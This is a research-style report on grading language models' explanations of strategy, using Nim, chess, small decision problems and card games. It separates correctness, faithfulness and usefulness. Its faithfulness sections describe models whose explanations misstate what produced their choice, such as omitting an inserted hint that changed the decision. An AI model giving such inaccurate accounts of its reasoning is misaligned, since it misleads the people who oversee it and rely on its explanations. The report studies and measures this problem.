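# Grading language models' explanations of strategy

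## What a strategic explanation claims, and what it can be checked against

A strategic explanation is a text about why an action or plan is better than its alternatives, given what others may do. Chess annotators, poker coaches and management consultants all write them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce them on request for almost any decision. These explanations usually read well, but they can be wrong. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from before the GPT-6 series, explain chess moves to an intermediate player. Without chess software to consult, the model got 22% of the checkable statements wrong.

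Graders need something to compare an explanation with. Games are a convenient place to start because their rules are fixed and the best move is often known.

### The vocabulary

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) defined a strategy as a process for choosing a move in any given position. The definition sets no standard of quality, so always playing the first legal move on a numbered list counts as a strategy, as does picking a move at random.

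A game tree is a diagram of everything that could happen in a game. Each point is a position, each branch is a legal move, and each path ends in a result. The value of a position is the result that follows if both sides play perfectly from there. In a game like chess, with no dice or hidden cards, every position is a win for one side or a draw, and in principle one can find out which by working backward. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, define this method, called backward induction, as finding the best choice at each of the last moves of the game, taking those choices as given, then stepping back a move and repeating.

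A best action is any move that leads to the highest value the player can get, and there may be several. The main line is the sequence of best moves for both sides. Shannon gives a small example in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. White assumes that Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, which makes the three moves worth +1, −7 and −6. White plays the move worth +1, and the main line is that move followed by Black's best reply.

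A game is solved when its result under perfect play is known. Tic-tac-toe is a draw, Connect Four is a win for the first player, and checkers was shown to be a draw in 2007, after 18 years of computation. The result alone may be of little use for grading explanations. Shannon proves that White can at least draw a version of chess in which players may pass. If White has a winning opening move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the same position in mirror image, so Black has no winning move either. The proof doesn't show which opening move is best, and a grader who wants to compare moves needs the values of positions throughout the game tree.

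Ordinary chess has been solved only for endings with up to seven pieces. Assuming about 30 legal moves per turn and a 40-move game, Shannon estimated that there are about 10<sup>120</sup> variations. A machine checking one per microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to finish. Graders instead use an engine, a program that plays far better than people, and treat its assessments as nearly exact. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), game programs have used the same basic design since the earliest attempts. A search function looks ahead through the game tree, and an evaluation function scores the positions it reaches.

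Chance and secrecy make strategic explanations harder to check, but not impossible. When dice or accidents affect the outcome, the value becomes a probability of success. In rock-paper-scissors, the safest strategy is to choose each option a third of the time, so an explanation of why rock was the best throw is confused unless it relies on knowledge of the opponent.

### One position in Nim

Nim is small enough to work through completely. Objects lie in piles, and players take turns removing one or more from a single pile. The player who takes the last object wins. Suppose the piles hold 3, 4 and 5 objects.

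Bouton (1901) named and solved the game of Nim in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*. His method is to write the size of each pile in binary and examine the columns of digits.

| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Binary sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row has a 1 wherever the column above holds an odd number of ones. Programmers call this operation "xor", and here 3 xor 4 xor 5 = 010, or 2 in ordinary notation. Bouton proved that the player about to move loses, against correct play, exactly when the binary sum is zero. The player facing 3, 4 and 5 can therefore win, but only by leaving a sum of zero.

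Only one move brings the sum to zero. The player has to replace a pile with its size xor 2, which would turn 3 into 1, 4 into 6 or 5 into 7. Piles cannot grow, so the winning move is to take 2 from the pile of 3. This leaves (1, 4, 5), which has an even number of 1s in every binary column.

The proof is short. A player who faces all-even columns must change exactly one pile, which makes at least one column odd. The other player then finds the leftmost odd column, picks a pile with a 1 in that column, changes that 1 to a 0, and sets the digits to its right so that every column is even. The new number is smaller, so the move is legal. The empty table also has all-even columns, so the player who keeps restoring them takes the last object.

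Now take two explanations of the winning move.

> Take 2 from the pile of 3, because that makes the binary sum zero.

> Take 2 from the pile of 3, because that leaves an even total.

Both explanations come with the right move, and both contain a true statement about the position it leaves, (1, 4, 5), which totals 10. The move wins because the binary sum of the piles is zero. A zero binary sum requires an even number of 1s in the ones column, which makes the total even, so every winning move leaves an even total. But many losing moves do too. For example, taking 2 from the pile of 4 leaves (3, 2, 5), which also totals 10, and the opponent wins by taking 4 from the pile of 5. Of the twelve legal moves from (3, 4, 5), five leave an even total, and four of those lose.

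The even-total rule can also be tested without any theory. There are 120 positions with at most 3, 4 and 5 objects in the three piles, and backward induction labels each as won or lost for the player who must move next. A move should leave one of the 18 lost positions. All 18 have even totals, but so do 42 of the won positions. A grader who looked only at the move, or only at whether the stated fact was true, would give both explanations full marks.

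Language models do write explanations like the even-total one. Hebbar and colleagues print a commentary on a queen check whose point is a rook sacrifice that wins the opposing queen. The commentary correctly calls the check the strongest move, and its individual statements are defensible, but it never mentions the sacrifice.

In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), language-model agents play Nim with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 stones. They also play it in disguise, as a game about dimming four light bulbs or a story about four characters fleeing a danger. Every version has the same game tree, so an explanation about bulbs can be checked against the same solution as one about stones.

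### Kinds of claim

An explanation is rarely true or false as a whole. Hebbar and colleagues use a language model to break chess commentary into single claims, and sort them into 18 types to determine which chess tools should check them. One of their examples is a sentence describing a queen move as centralising the queen, attacking a bishop and preparing to invade along a file. The queen is in the centre, but it does not attack the bishop, and a pawn blocks the file. Six broader kinds of claim are enough for strategy in general.

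| Kind of claim | Example from the Nim position | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact about the position | "The move leaves 1, 4 and 5." | The rules and a count |
| Verdict | "The move wins." | The position's exact value, or an engine's score |
| Comparison | "It beats taking 2 from the pile of 4." | The values of both resulting positions |
| Predicted reply | "If the opponent takes 3 from the pile of 5, taking 1 from the pile of 4 keeps the win." | The game tree below the move, or records of how the opponent plays |
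| General principle | "Always leave an even total." | A proof, or a search for counterexamples |
| Motive | "I chose the move because of the binary sum." | Evidence about how the model reached its choice |

Gross and Spieker (2026) build the tests in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* on the same idea. They argue that any explanation of a decision comes down to claims about states and actions, such as that an action is suboptimal or a state is a dead end. A model that gets those claims wrong cannot explain anything soundly. Getting them right is necessary but not sufficient, as the even-total explanation shows.

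The word "because" causes much of the difficulty. "It wins because the total is even" is a useful explanation only if even totals win in general. The sentence therefore relies on a general principle even when nobody states one, and a grader can test that principle by looking at other moves with the same feature. Hebbar and colleagues take a step towards this by having their checker examine the stated relation between claims as well as the claims themselves.

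Outside solved games, principles seldom survive a test that strict. Shannon lists familiar chess maxims, such as putting rooks on open files, and says they have only "a kind of statistical validity"; probably every one of them has counterexamples. An explanation that cites such a maxim may be right about most positions and wrong about the one on the board. Even the binary-sum rule depends on the rules of the game. If the player who takes the last object loses, Bouton's theory needs an exception near the end, where the winner must leave an odd number of single-object piles. (From 3, 4 and 5 the right move happens to be the same.)

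Comparisons are easy to overlook because people often leave them implicit. In *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games*, Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues (2018) collected comments that players on an online forum had attached to their own games, and sorted the sentences into six overlapping categories. Only 3.7% explicitly compared moves, while about 31% gave a plan or rationale and 30% were general remarks. But calling a move the best also compares it with every alternative, which in the Nim position means eleven comparisons.

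A predicted reply may be meant as the best move or as the move a particular opponent will make. The first claim can be checked against the game tree, but solving the game cannot settle the second. After (1, 4, 5), for example, every reply loses against correct play, so the tree gives no reason to expect one over another. Plans raise a related difficulty, because the checker that Hebbar and colleagues built accepts a plan if its follow-up moves are possible, even if the plan is unsound.

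A tool that looks only at the board cannot check a player's motives. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 are a common example in accounts of Nim, so a model could recall the answer and add the binary-sum argument afterwards. The explanation would then be correct, because its claims about the game are true, but not faithful, because it would not describe what led the model to the move. (A third standard is usefulness, which is whether reading the explanation helps someone make better decisions.) Hebbar and colleagues discard statements about what a player feared or intended before checking the rest, along with general chess wisdom that a commentator has not applied to the position.

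Strong play does not reveal the motive either. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) describe two chess networks. One reached grandmaster level with no explicit search. In the other, Leela Chess Zero, researchers found internal signals about future moves that influenced the present one. Someone looking only at the moves could not tell which kind of process produced them. Of the 84 groups of recent chess studies they mapped, 63 dealt with choosing a move, six assessed whether explanations were correct or useful, and five assessed whether reasoning was faithful.

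### The ladder of references

For claims about what is best, the things a grader can check against fall into a rough order of reliability.

The strongest check on a strategic explanation is an exact solution. Gross and Spieker use probabilistic model checking, which examines every reachable state of a formally described environment. In one of their examples, a step on slippery ground reaches the intended square with probability 0.8, and the method still finds the highest possible chance of success from each square and all the best actions. These results are certain only for the environment as described, so if the description leaves out something that matters in the real situation, they won't answer the question that matters there.

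The next check is an engine, which covers far larger games than those that have been solved but returns an estimated score instead of a win, draw or loss.

The later outcome, meaning whether the move or plan worked, ranks below the engine as evidence. It is the evidence people most often have, and it is weaker than it looks. Suppose a player follows the even-total rule and leaves (3, 2, 5), which loses against correct play. The opponent has ten legal replies, and only one of them wins. An opponent who moves at random will miss it nine times in ten, which gives the first player a winning position again, and the resulting victory will seem to confirm the rule. Repeated play against strong opponents would expose the mistake, but a company that enters a market does so once and never observes what would have happened had it stayed out.

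A strategic explanation can also be checked against expert opinion. Hebbar and colleagues asked four fairly strong amateur players to judge 50 claims from chess commentaries, with engine analysis in front of them. Pairs of players agreed on 73% to 91% of the claims. These were mostly narrow claims about a visible board, so there is little reason to expect closer agreement on whether a merger was wise.

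At the lowest level, there is nothing to check an explanation against. Gross and Spieker point out that people use the same language models to explain decisions in settings where no formal model exists and nobody can compute the right answer. They argue that results from small solvable environments indicate how far to trust explanations in these settings. That is true only if a language model makes similar errors in both, which a test that needs a formal model cannot show by itself.

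## Correct, faithful and useful are different standards

Someone who calls an explanation good may mean that it is true, that it shows how the model decided, or that it helps the reader. An explanation can meet one of these standards and fail the others, so a grade means little unless the grader says which standard they used.

### Definitions

An explanation is correct if what it says about the game is true. Both the stated facts and the general principle behind a "because" must be true, so the even-total explanation of the Nim move is incorrect even though the total is even. The grader compares the text with the game and does not need to know who or what wrote it.

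An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that led the model to its decision. This is the usual definition, from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). The grader therefore needs evidence about that reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out asking people whether an explanation looks faithful, because people who could tell would not need the explanation. They also rule out grading against an answer key, because a wrong decision needs explaining as much as a right one.

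*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that graders can count. The experimenter inserts something into the input, and a faithful explanation mentions the insertion if and only if it changed the decision. Suppose the experimenter adds a tip to the Nim prompt that recommends taking 2 from the pile of 3, and the model switches to that move. A faithful explanation has to mention the tip, even if it also gives a good binary-sum argument for the move.

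Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the process, and Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough for its purpose. At a minimum, though, an explanation has to depend on the model it is meant to explain, and some don't. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points to explanation methods whose output stays the same after researchers randomise the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does.

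An explanation is useful if a reader makes better decisions with it than without it. Ciancarini and Pareschi measure how much a chess program benefits a player by subtracting the player's performance alone from the player's performance with the program. The same method works for explanations if both groups of readers see the recommended move and only one group sees the reasons for it. If only one group saw the move, the difference between the groups would include the benefit of knowing the move.

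Plausibility is how convincing a reader finds the text, so it depends heavily on who is reading. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation whose technical terms may persuade a layperson, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed.

| Property | Question | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Are the claims about the game true? | The game |
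| Faithfulness | Did the stated reasons produce the decision? | The model's decision process |
| Usefulness | Does the reader decide better? | The reader's decisions, with and without the text |
| Plausibility | Does the text convince? | The reader's opinion |

Researchers often treat correctness, faithfulness and usefulness as one standard. Ciancarini and Pareschi separate three questions about a chess system: whether it can produce an explanation, whether the explanation is right or useful, and whether it is faithful. But their scheme still puts correctness and usefulness in one category, so it doesn't distinguish explanations that are true but that nobody can use. Only nine of the 84 groups of studies they mapped dealt with explanation as a part of strategic reasoning.

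*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) sets different standards. The recommended move should be close to the best, the explanation should support that move by analysing alternatives, and the prose should be coherent. Coherence here includes fluency and having few false statements. A system could meet all three standards even if its commentary had nothing to do with how it chose the move.

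### Cases where the standards come apart

A chess model might recognise a pattern, play the right move, and attach a note that a grandmaster once wrote about such positions. The note is correct, and a student may learn from it, but it is not faithful because the grandmaster's reasons played no part in the model's choice. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common way to build a similar system, in which developers train a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote. The generator produces convincing prose, but there is no guarantee that the prose has any connection to the decision.

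A model can also follow a bad rule and report it accurately. If it chooses Nim moves by looking for even totals, an explanation that gives this rule is faithful but incorrect. The explanation is still useful to the developer because it exposes the fault.

An endgame table lists every position with certain pieces on the board, along with its result, so a program can play perfectly by looking up each move. *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (Friedel, 2015) describes the table for rook and knight against two knights, and its title gives the number of positions with White to move. The longest win takes 262 moves, and only one first move wins. The program has no strategic reason for choosing that move. A faithful explanation would be that the table marks it as a win and the others as draws. That explanation is also correct, but it wouldn't help a player without the table choose a move in the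 next position. An explanation about restricting the enemy knights would misdescribe how the program chose the move, even if it fit the position.

Friedel thinks it quite likely that nobody will ever understand the point of these moves. He once showed two positions from this ending, twelve forced moves apart, to Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, and four analysts. He asked them which position came first. Kasparov burst out laughing because there was no way to tell.

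The complete tree of replies down to every checkmate is, in principle, a correct explanation of the opening move, but it is far too long for anyone to read. Similarly, all the arithmetic a language model performed is a perfectly faithful account of its choice. Herrewijnen and colleagues make a milder version of this point, that an explanation can track the decision process and still be too technical to act on.

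An explanation can even be useful without being correct or faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that answers questions about a text and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users trust the answers with highlighted content words more, so they make better decisions, although the highlights don't reflect how the system reached its answers.

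The Nim explanations give a less contrived example. The binary-sum explanation is correct, whether or not it is faithful, but it is useless to someone who doesn't know binary numbers. The even-total explanation is incorrect, but it helps a beginner who would otherwise move at random, because it rules out moves that leave an odd total, and none of those wins. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, this raises the chance of finding the winning move from one in twelve to one in five. A reader who already knew the binary rule and gave it up for this one would play worse.

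### The argument from good play

It is tempting to think that if a model plays well, its explanations can be trusted. The argument needs three premises:

1. A model that plays well has good reasons for its moves.
2. Those reasons are available to the part of the system that writes the explanation.
3. The writing reports them.

If all of them hold, the explanation is both correct and faithful. None of them is safe to assume.

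Good play does not require the kind of reasons a strategic explanation gives. A program that looks up its moves in an endgame table plays those endgames perfectly without them. Chess networks are harder to judge, because their moves alone do not show whether they look ahead.

Even where a move has good reasons behind it, whatever writes the explanation may have no access to them. In many chess systems, an engine picks the move and a language model writes the commentary from only the scores and lines that the engine provides. The chess program AlphaZero contained ideas worth teaching but could not write them down. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe how researchers extracted some of these ideas from its internal signals and showed example positions to four elite grandmasters, who then performed better.

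A language model seems more likely to have access to the reasons for a choice if it made the choice itself. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that it has this access. They argue that the model generates its explanation the same way as its answer, without any information about how it produced the answer. Their argument is based on how models are designed, and experiments in which researchers know the real cause of a decision are a better test.

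People have similar trouble explaining how they solved a problem. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hard solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. Maier would casually set a cord in motion as he walked past, and people who had been stuck typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that helped nobody. All of these people said that the useless hint had helped and denied that the real one had.

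Chess players can be wrong about their own thinking while they are still doing it. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave strong players a position with a familiar checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. The players found the familiar mate and said they were looking for a shorter one, but none of them found it. Their reports were sincere but unfaithful, since eye-tracking showed that they kept looking mostly at the squares involved in the mate they had already found.

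Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who lack access to the causes of their responses can still explain them confidently because they judge what would plausibly cause such a response. In one study, women read a file about a job applicant and then estimated how much details such as her academic record or a spilled cup of coffee had affected their opinion of her. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed what effect such details would have. For judgements of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For how much the readers liked her, their reports correlated −0.31 with the true effects, and the outsiders did about as badly.

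Readers were accurate where their culture has a clear idea of what ought to matter. Nisbett and Wilson give the same explanation for the partial accuracy of stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, who learn formal rules for weighing evidence. Chess has many such rules, so a model trained on chess books could give the textbook reason for a move and be right about the board, and perhaps about its own choice, without any access to how it chose.

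Nisbett and Wilson's case has weaknesses. They concede that the influences they studied may have been only one cause among several, so people who named a different cause were not necessarily wrong. They also concede that some people may have denied an influence because it sounded silly. A later reanalysis of the job-applicant data found evidence that participants did have access to what influenced their judgments.

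Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran a more careful test. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and earned money for accuracy, also judged the participant's weights, but their average correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So people seem to know something about their choices that an observer cannot infer, at least when they are told beforehand to pay attention to how they choose.

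None of this is evidence about language models, but the same comparison with an outsider applies to them. A model's account of its own choice shows access to how it made that choice only if the account is better than an outsider's guess from the same position. Early results are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour, though some were highly misleading.

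*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) comes closest to testing the argument from good play. Its models decided whether two database records describe the same thing. If good decisions brought faithful explanations, explanations should be more faithful when the answer is right. Claude 4.6's explanations were more faithful when it answered correctly, by about 0.47 on the study's measure, but for ChatGPT-5 and LLaMA-3.1 the difference was at most 0.05. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut Claude's gap to 0.09, so even for Claude the link between correctness and faithfulness depended on the prompt.

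Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, found that plausible explanations taken from other chess puzzles lowered the probability a model gave to the correct move. An explanation written before the move can therefore help cause it, whether or not its reasoning is good.

### Which standard should come first

There is a good case for judging explanations used in teaching by their correctness. Students will apply the principle in positions the teacher never sees, and how the model arrived at it doesn't affect their results. Usefulness also matters, because students learn nothing from a true explanation they can't follow. But a beginner who learns the even-total rule will keep losing to opponents who know the correct one.

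Faithfulness matters most when people use explanations to oversee a model. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the model relied on something else, a convincing explanation may be the worst possible outcome. Even an accurate explanation of why people reoffend would not help, because the judge needs to know what this model used.

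The right standard for advice is harder to settle. Someone choosing a plan wants to make a better choice, which favours usefulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, yet they also propose treating explanations as arguments for people to weigh, whatever produced them. These positions are compatible only if the need for faithfulness depends on how much of the argument the reader can check. A player who can verify every line of a chess explanation doesn't need to know where it came from. An executive reading a case for a merger can verify much less and is partly relying on the model's judgement, so it matters whether the stated reasons are the ones behind the recommendation.

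## Checking claims against an exact solution

Gross and Spieker used exact solutions to build a systematic test of correctness. In their setting, a language model explains the decisions of another program, such as a controller that learned by trial and error. The test checks whether the model gets right the facts that such an explanation would need.

### A problem small enough to solve by hand

The problems are Markov decision processes, which have a set of states, some actions in each state, and probabilities for where each action leads. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the player got there. A model-checking program computes V(s), the highest possible probability of eventually reaching the goal from state s, and Q(s,a), the probability of reaching it from s if the player takes action a first and plays perfectly afterwards.

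Suppose a robot starts at a camp and must cross a bridge to reach its charger. From the camp, a path reaches the bridge with probability 0.9 and otherwise loops back to the camp. A ledge reaches the bridge with probability 0.8 and otherwise drops the robot into a pit, which it cannot leave. The robot can also wait. On the bridge, the robot reaches the charger with probability 0.9 if it walks and 0.6 if it runs. Otherwise it falls into the pit.

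| State | Action | Q(s,a) | V(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Walk | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| | Run | 0.60 | |
| Camp | Path | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| | Wait | 0.90 | |
| | Ledge | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | |
| Pit | None | | 0 |

The path is worth 0.90 because the robot can retry until it reaches the bridge. An action's regret is the gap between its value and the best available value, so taking the ledge has a regret of 0.18.

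The pit is a dead end, meaning a state with V(s) = 0. The bridge is a bottleneck, because every successful route passes through it. The program confirms this by changing the problem so that the robot can never leave the bridge, which drops the camp's value to zero.

The problem has no deadline, so waiting once is as good as following the path. A grader therefore has to accept "wait" as a best action, even though a robot that always waited would never reach the charger. Gross and Spieker similarly warn that a model can pass the best-action questions and still fail to reach the goal if it makes every decision itself.

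Combining exact numbers can also produce a false claim. A second calculation gives the lowest possible probability of ever entering an unsafe state. For the camp this is 0, since the robot can wait there forever. It would be wrong to say that the robot has a 90% chance of reaching the charger with no risk of the pit, because the two numbers come from different plans.

### The test and its results

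Gross and Spieker used ten types of question. Some are about one state: how likely success is, whether the state is a bottleneck, which action is best or worst, and how all the actions rank. Others are about whether a group of states contains a bottleneck or a dead end. The rest are about which of two states is more promising, safer, or the bottleneck.

Each candidate was scored for difficulty so that hard cases could be chosen. For best-action questions, the score is the share of actions that are not best. That share is 1/3 at the camp and 1/2 on the bridge, so the bridge ranks first. Pairs of states count as harder when their values are closer. For bottlenecks, the hard cases include decoys that lie on many routes but that a successful route can avoid.

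The difficulty score for ranking questions is flawed because it counts a small gap between neighbouring actions as hard. A tie therefore gets the maximum score, even though the grader accepts tied actions in either order. In the published results, the three models ranked actions better on the supposedly hard states than on random ones in 11 of 21 comparisons, and worse in only three. Across all question types and answerers, scores were lower on the selected states in 75 of 220 comparisons and higher in 61.

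The seven environments included a slippery grid, a stock-trading task, a dam-control task, and the river-crossing puzzle with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage. Each question type was limited to 20 states. Three open-weight models answered the questions, and random answers served as a baseline.

| Answerer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, a reasoning model | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 |
| Random answers | 0.51 |
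| Gemma 3 1B | 0.43 |

Gross and Spieker describe these scores as shares of test cases passed, but they seem to include partial credit. On questions that ask for a probability in a job-scheduling task, the random baseline scored 0.75, even though a random guess would almost never match the exact value. If the true value is one half, a random guess is off by a quarter on average, so partial credit of one minus the error would average 0.75.

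Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the river-crossing puzzle, which is famous enough for a model to have memorised, and 0.59 on job scheduling, where random answers scored 0.53. The hardest questions asked models to find dead ends, with an average score of 0.59, followed by those that asked for the worst action, at 0.60. The dead-end questions had equal numbers of yes and no answers, so random guessing would score about 0.50. The smallest model scored exactly 0.50 on them in all seven environments, as it would if it gave the same answer every time. These weaknesses matter for a model that explains strategy, because arguing for one action often requires saying what is wrong with another.

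### Does a faithful explanation require passing?

Gross and Spieker argue that it does, since in their view every explanation rests on claims of the kind they test.

If faithfulness means describing what actually led to a decision, an explainer can be faithful and still be wrong about the task. Suppose a robot's controller takes an unsafe ledge because it rates the ledge as safe. An explainer that reports this is faithful, even if it would also rate the ledge as safe when asked. A model that picks Nim moves by even totals and reports that rule is also faithful, although the rule is wrong.

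Gross and Spieker use "faithful" to mean faithful to the environment, which this report calls "correct". They state that their test does not show whether a model's wording reflects its own computation.

A model can also fail the test and still give a correct explanation, because the explanation makes a few claims about one situation and the failed questions may be about others. The test is better evidence of how often to expect errors than of whether a particular explanation is correct. A model that regularly misidentifies the worst action will probably make mistakes when it explains why an alternative is bad.

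The main limit is that the models returned short structured answers, such as an ordered list of actions, rather than written explanations. A program could compare these answers with the solution, but a model that ranks the path higher than the ledge might still write a false explanation for that ranking.

### Turning prose into claims

To grade prose against a solution, researchers usually have a language model split it into single claims and then check each one. Take this explanation of the robot's choice:

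> The path is probably best, because the ledge is risky and everything depends on reaching the bridge.

A splitter might return three claims: the path is best, the ledge is risky, and the robot has to reach the bridge. The first is true if "best" allows ties and false if it means better than every alternative. The second is neither true nor false until someone sets a threshold for "risky". The third is true, but it is no reason to prefer the path, because the ledge leads to the bridge too. The list also leaves out the words "probably" and "because" from the original explanation.

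Some of these losses come from the instructions given to the splitter. *IntroConformal* (2026), which checks descriptions of images, uses a prompt that tells the splitter to restate hedged claims as direct assertions and to omit evaluative claims that the image cannot confirm. If the same prompt were applied to strategy, the splitter would turn "this may lose" into "this loses", which penalises a careful writer. It might also drop "risky", so a vague writer's claim would go unchecked.

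Other systems are designed to keep more of the original. The splitter in *TRUST Agents* (2026), a system for checking news, returns a logical formula that connects the claims, along with any causal links between them. That would preserve the "because", although someone would still have to check it. *VISTA* (2025), which checks conversations, requires the splitter to list presuppositions as separate claims, so "Don't repeat the mistake of taking the ledge" would yield the claim that taking the ledge was a mistake.

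An explanation's score also depends on how finely it is split into claims. When Hebbar and colleagues graded chess commentary, they counted a claim as correct only if every statement in it was correct. In the same commentaries, GPT-5.4 had an error rate of 22% for individual statements but got only 54% of the larger claims entirely right. Splitting can also separate a claim from the sequence of moves it refers to, and the checker may then reject a true claim.

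Checking claims one by one does not penalise omissions, so a commentary that said only "The path leads to the bridge" would get full marks. Hebbar and colleagues therefore also measured what share of the points in an expert's commentary each model covered, and the best result was 61%. But each set of points came from a single expert, so a commentary that followed a different sound line got no credit for it.

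An exact solution does not list the reasons an explanation should give. In the robot problem, the solver returns only the values 0.90 and 0.72. A writer could defend the path by multiplying out the probabilities or by pointing out that a failed attempt carries no penalty, and both arguments are sound. A fair grader would accept any set of true claims that together establish the verdict, but to decide whether they establish it, the grader would in effect have to check a proof.

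### Starting from the proof

Another approach is to start with a proof and have the model put it into words. Maiya, Alghamdi and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder came to this approach after asking o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, to solve small Sudoku puzzles and explain the solutions. In *Explaining Puzzle Solutions in Natural Language* (2025), they had experts rate its explanations for 20 puzzles, 65% of which it had solved. The experts judged that the explanation justified the solution in only 5% of their ratings.

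*Explaining Hitori Puzzles* (Pacheco, Somenzi and colleagues, 2025) then separated proving a step from explaining it. In Hitori, the player shades squares on a grid of numbers. No unshaded number may repeat in a row or column, shaded squares may not share an edge, and the unshaded squares must stay connected. The logic solver Z3 proves each step, and the language model DeepSeek R1 turns the proof into English.

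A proof of the whole solution is far too long to explain. For one 5 × 5 puzzle, it ran to 82,438 characters. So the researchers had the solver prove one square at a time, starting with squares that need only the first two rules and treating each result as known in later proofs. The combined proofs for that puzzle were more than 25 times shorter. Where a step depended on the connection rule, the tool drew a picture instead.

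Two experts rated each of 275 explained steps from 1 to 5. The ranges below cover two versions of the prompt, one of which gave the model more of the puzzle's history than the other.

| Criterion | Trivial steps | Complex steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.96–3.34 | 4.40–4.48 |
| Contains false statements (lower is better) | 2.40–2.52 | 1.42–1.64 |
| Covers what the proof needs | 3.94–4.24 | 4.44–4.52 |
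| Clear | 4.24–4.30 | 4.34 |

The model did worse on trivial steps than on complex ones. Pacheco and colleagues attribute this to imprecise wording of very short proofs, and add that the worked examples in the prompt resembled the complex steps. The raters also agreed less about the trivial steps (a weighted kappa of 0.42, against 0.6 for complex ones, where 1 is perfect agreement), partly because one was more lenient about imprecision. Yet they found the explanations of trivial steps almost as clear as the others, so clarity was a poor guide to correctness.

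One of the study's examples shows how a model can introduce an error when translating a valid proof. The proof assumes that a square is shaded and derives two adjacent shaded squares, which the rules forbid. In the model's version, one of those squares "must remain unshaded", but the next line treats it as shaded. The conclusion is right, but a reader who follows the argument closely will get stuck.

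Hitori has no opponent, and each step follows by logic, so no action is merely better than another. A proof that a strategic choice is right would have to cover the alternatives and the opponent's replies to them.

### Chess endgames

Chess endgames with few pieces seem ideal for grading strategic explanations, because tablebases (endgame tables) already hold their exact results. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) used tablebases to label moves in human games, counting a move as an error if and only if it worsened the result under perfect play. This standard treats all winning moves as equal, even one that makes the win take much longer.

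Nobody seems to have published a study that grades language models' explanations against a tablebase. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025) sketches a best-move question based on the Syzygy tablebases, but its experiments did not use them.

Parfenova came closer, comparing explanations of 200 endgame puzzles with the solutions from the chess site Lichess and an engine's scores. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, often named the right theme without finding the right move. In rook endings, it gave the puzzle's solution 9% of the time when its explanation mentioned an expected theme, such as rook activity, and 14% of the time when it did not. In pawn endings, the figures were 14% and 11%.

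For positions within its range, a tablebase could show whether a predicted reply changed the result and whether the model's move kept the win, but not whether "rook activity" was the reason. *Learning to Play* notes that correct endgame play sometimes looks artificial and counter-intuitive. In such positions, a familiar theme may not explain why a move works.

### Hidden cards and mixed strategies

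In poker and similar games, there may be no single right move, because an opponent can exploit a player who always bluffs or never does. Perfect play in these games is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. It often requires a mixed strategy, which chooses between actions with fixed probabilities.

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models play 50 two-player card games, newly generated so that the models could not have memorised the solutions. In one game with a J, a Q and a K, both players know who holds the Q. At equilibrium, the other player always bets with a K and bluffs with a J with probability 9/13. If the J and K are equally likely at first, a bet is a bluff with probability (9/13) ÷ (1 + 9/13) = 9/22, or about 41%. At that rate, calling and folding are worth the same to the player with the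 Q.

When calling and folding are tied for the best action, a grader who accepted only one of them would be wrong. Regret is a better measure here. Shadarevian and colleagues define it as the number of chips an action gives up compared with the best action when the rest of the deal follows the equilibrium, so both moves have zero regret.

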